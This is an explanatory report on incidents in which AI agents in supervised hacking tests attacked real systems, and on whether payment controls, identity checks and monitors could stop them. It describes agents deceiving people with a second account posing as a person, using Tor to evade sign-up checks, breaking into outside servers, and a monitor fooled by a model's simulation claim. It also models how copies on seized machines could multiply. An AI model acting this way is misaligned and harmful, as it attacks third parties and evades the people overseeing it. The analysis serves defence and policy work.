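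In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed they were in a simulation. Its September follow-up withdrew much of that explanation. When researchers replayed the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The follow-up also reported a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

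### The fake reviewer at the AI Security Institute

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unapproved actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

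In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project on GitHub, a site for sharing and reviewing code. According to the technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the agent then created a second account and used it to endorse the change while posing as another person. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the project's maintainer that the change contained malware, and the maintainer rejected it.

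AISI ended all the runs within an hour of an alert on 28 July about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agents had obtained GitHub accounts and, briefly, access to an isolated environment in which a suspicious outsider had opened the malicious code. The agents obtained no money, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

The agent used Tor to get around GitHub's sign-up checks, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Using Tor got it the accounts but also led AISI to discover it. The agent was pretending to be a person, so it could easily have omitted an agent ID.

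A personhood credential could have done more. The deception depended on two accounts looking like two people, and a limit of one account per credential would have blocked the second account unless somebody lent the agent a credential. The limit would not have stopped the malicious change, which the agent could have submitted from an account that was openly a machine's. GitHub would also have to close accounts quickly after misuse, because one agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

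### Known sponsors who found out late

Nobody needed an agent ID to establish who was responsible for these agents, because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were running them, kept records of what they did and came forward themselves. These organizations were also the kind of sponsor that liability rules work best on, since they were easy to find and could switch the agents off, but they were slower to learn that the agents needed to be stopped.

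| Agents | When they acted | When their developer or tester found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's, at three organisations | From April | 24 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August |
| AISI's | 25–28 July | 28 July |

Two of the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models had entered had not noticed before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. An agent ID in their records would have helped only if they had checked them. The runs had already ended on their own when Anthropic found them, so tracing them could help with repairs but could not stop the agents.

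Anthropic says that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it described in July. Monitoring the model's written reasoning was less reliable. One of Anthropic's new monitors does this and would have missed the PyPI attack, because it also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

### Buying a resource and taking it

Payment controls work only when an agent buys a resource, because they depend on a transfer that a bank, card network, stablecoin issuer or seller can refuse. An agent that uses a resource without the owner's agreement makes no transfer, so these businesses have nothing to refuse and don't learn of the use. Only the owner can stop it, by securing the machine or removing the agent.

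Agents can also get what they need by signing up for something free. The owner has agreed to supply it, but there is again no payment to check. The incidents include examples of all of these.

| What the agents wanted | How they got it, or tried to | Could a payment check apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A phone number | Mythos 5 tried to pay for one and failed | Yes |
| An email address | Mythos 5 used a free service | No |
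| Accounts at PyPI and GitHub | Mythos 5 signed up for free | No |
| Storage for stolen files | OpenAI's agents used a stranger's account | No |
| A computer from which to reach Hugging Face | An OpenAI agent broke into a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company | No |
| Hugging Face's servers | OpenAI's agents broke in | No |

Payment controls could apply to only one of the six rows. Identity checks at sign-up could also cover the free accounts. The last three rows depend on security, and a spending limit of zero would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face.

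An agent can also take one resource to buy another. A payment made with stolen credentials goes through a payment company, which can refuse it. If an agent earns cryptocurrency with somebody else's chips, as the agent at Alibaba tried to do, and can pay a seller directly, the payment is harder to stop.

Copies running on machines they have taken over pay no rent, so their population's growth depends on how long each copy runs before the owner removes it and how long it needs to break into another suitable machine. Suppose breaking in takes four weeks. If owners remove each copy after two weeks on average, a hundred copies leave about 50 successors, and the population dies out. If owners take 12 weeks, a hundred copies leave about 300. Declining cards and freezing wallets changes neither period unless the agent has to buy something for the break-in, as Mythos 5 tried to do.

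The earliest case in Anthropic's July report went unnoticed for roughly 12 weeks, but an agent running permanently on someone else's hardware would be easier to notice, because its model would tie up the owner's chips. None of these agents tried that. OpenAI says its agents used Hugging Face's machines to run commands and collect credentials and data, while the models stayed on OpenAI's chips. Anthropic says that none of the models in its July report copied itself out. The incidents are therefore good evidence that agents can take access and data, but none involved an agent taking the hardware it would need to run independently.

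### Whether supervised tests say anything about a lone agent

Arguably, these incidents have little to do with an agent that must pay its own costs. The testers told the models to hack something, removed the filters and provided the chips. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. AISI warns that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere. Most of its 19 cases came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

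The number of incidents also doesn't give a usable rate. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but many of the other runs may never have reached the internet or had any reason to look beyond the exercise. Anthropic later rebuilt part of the PyPI situation as a simulation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Each time, the newer models first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave on the real internet.

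A lone agent could occasionally afford the chips for a run like Anthropic's if a model of similar ability fitted on one server with eight H100s. Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and renting the server for that long would cost between $228 and $775 at the early 2024 price. The agent would have much more trouble affording an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents and many failed attempts.

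The missing filters in these tests also match some real conditions because, unlike a hosted agent, an agent that runs an open-weight model has no provider to filter its requests. Open models trail closed ones on hacking tasks by only months, so such agents may soon be able to run models with abilities like those of Mythos 5.

Supervision was also light. In the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, nobody understood what the agents were doing until the break-ins were over. An agent acting alone would have no tester who might read its records later and warn the victims.

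The objection is strongest on money. These agents had no bills to pay, so the tests don't show whether they could have turned stolen access into a steady income. The one known attempt to get money, by Mythos 5, failed. To support itself with what it stole, a lone agent would have to sell the data or credentials, or use them to steal money, and then keep and spend the proceeds. Payment controls would then apply again, unless the agent found a buyer who paid in cryptocurrency and a seller of compute who accepted it.
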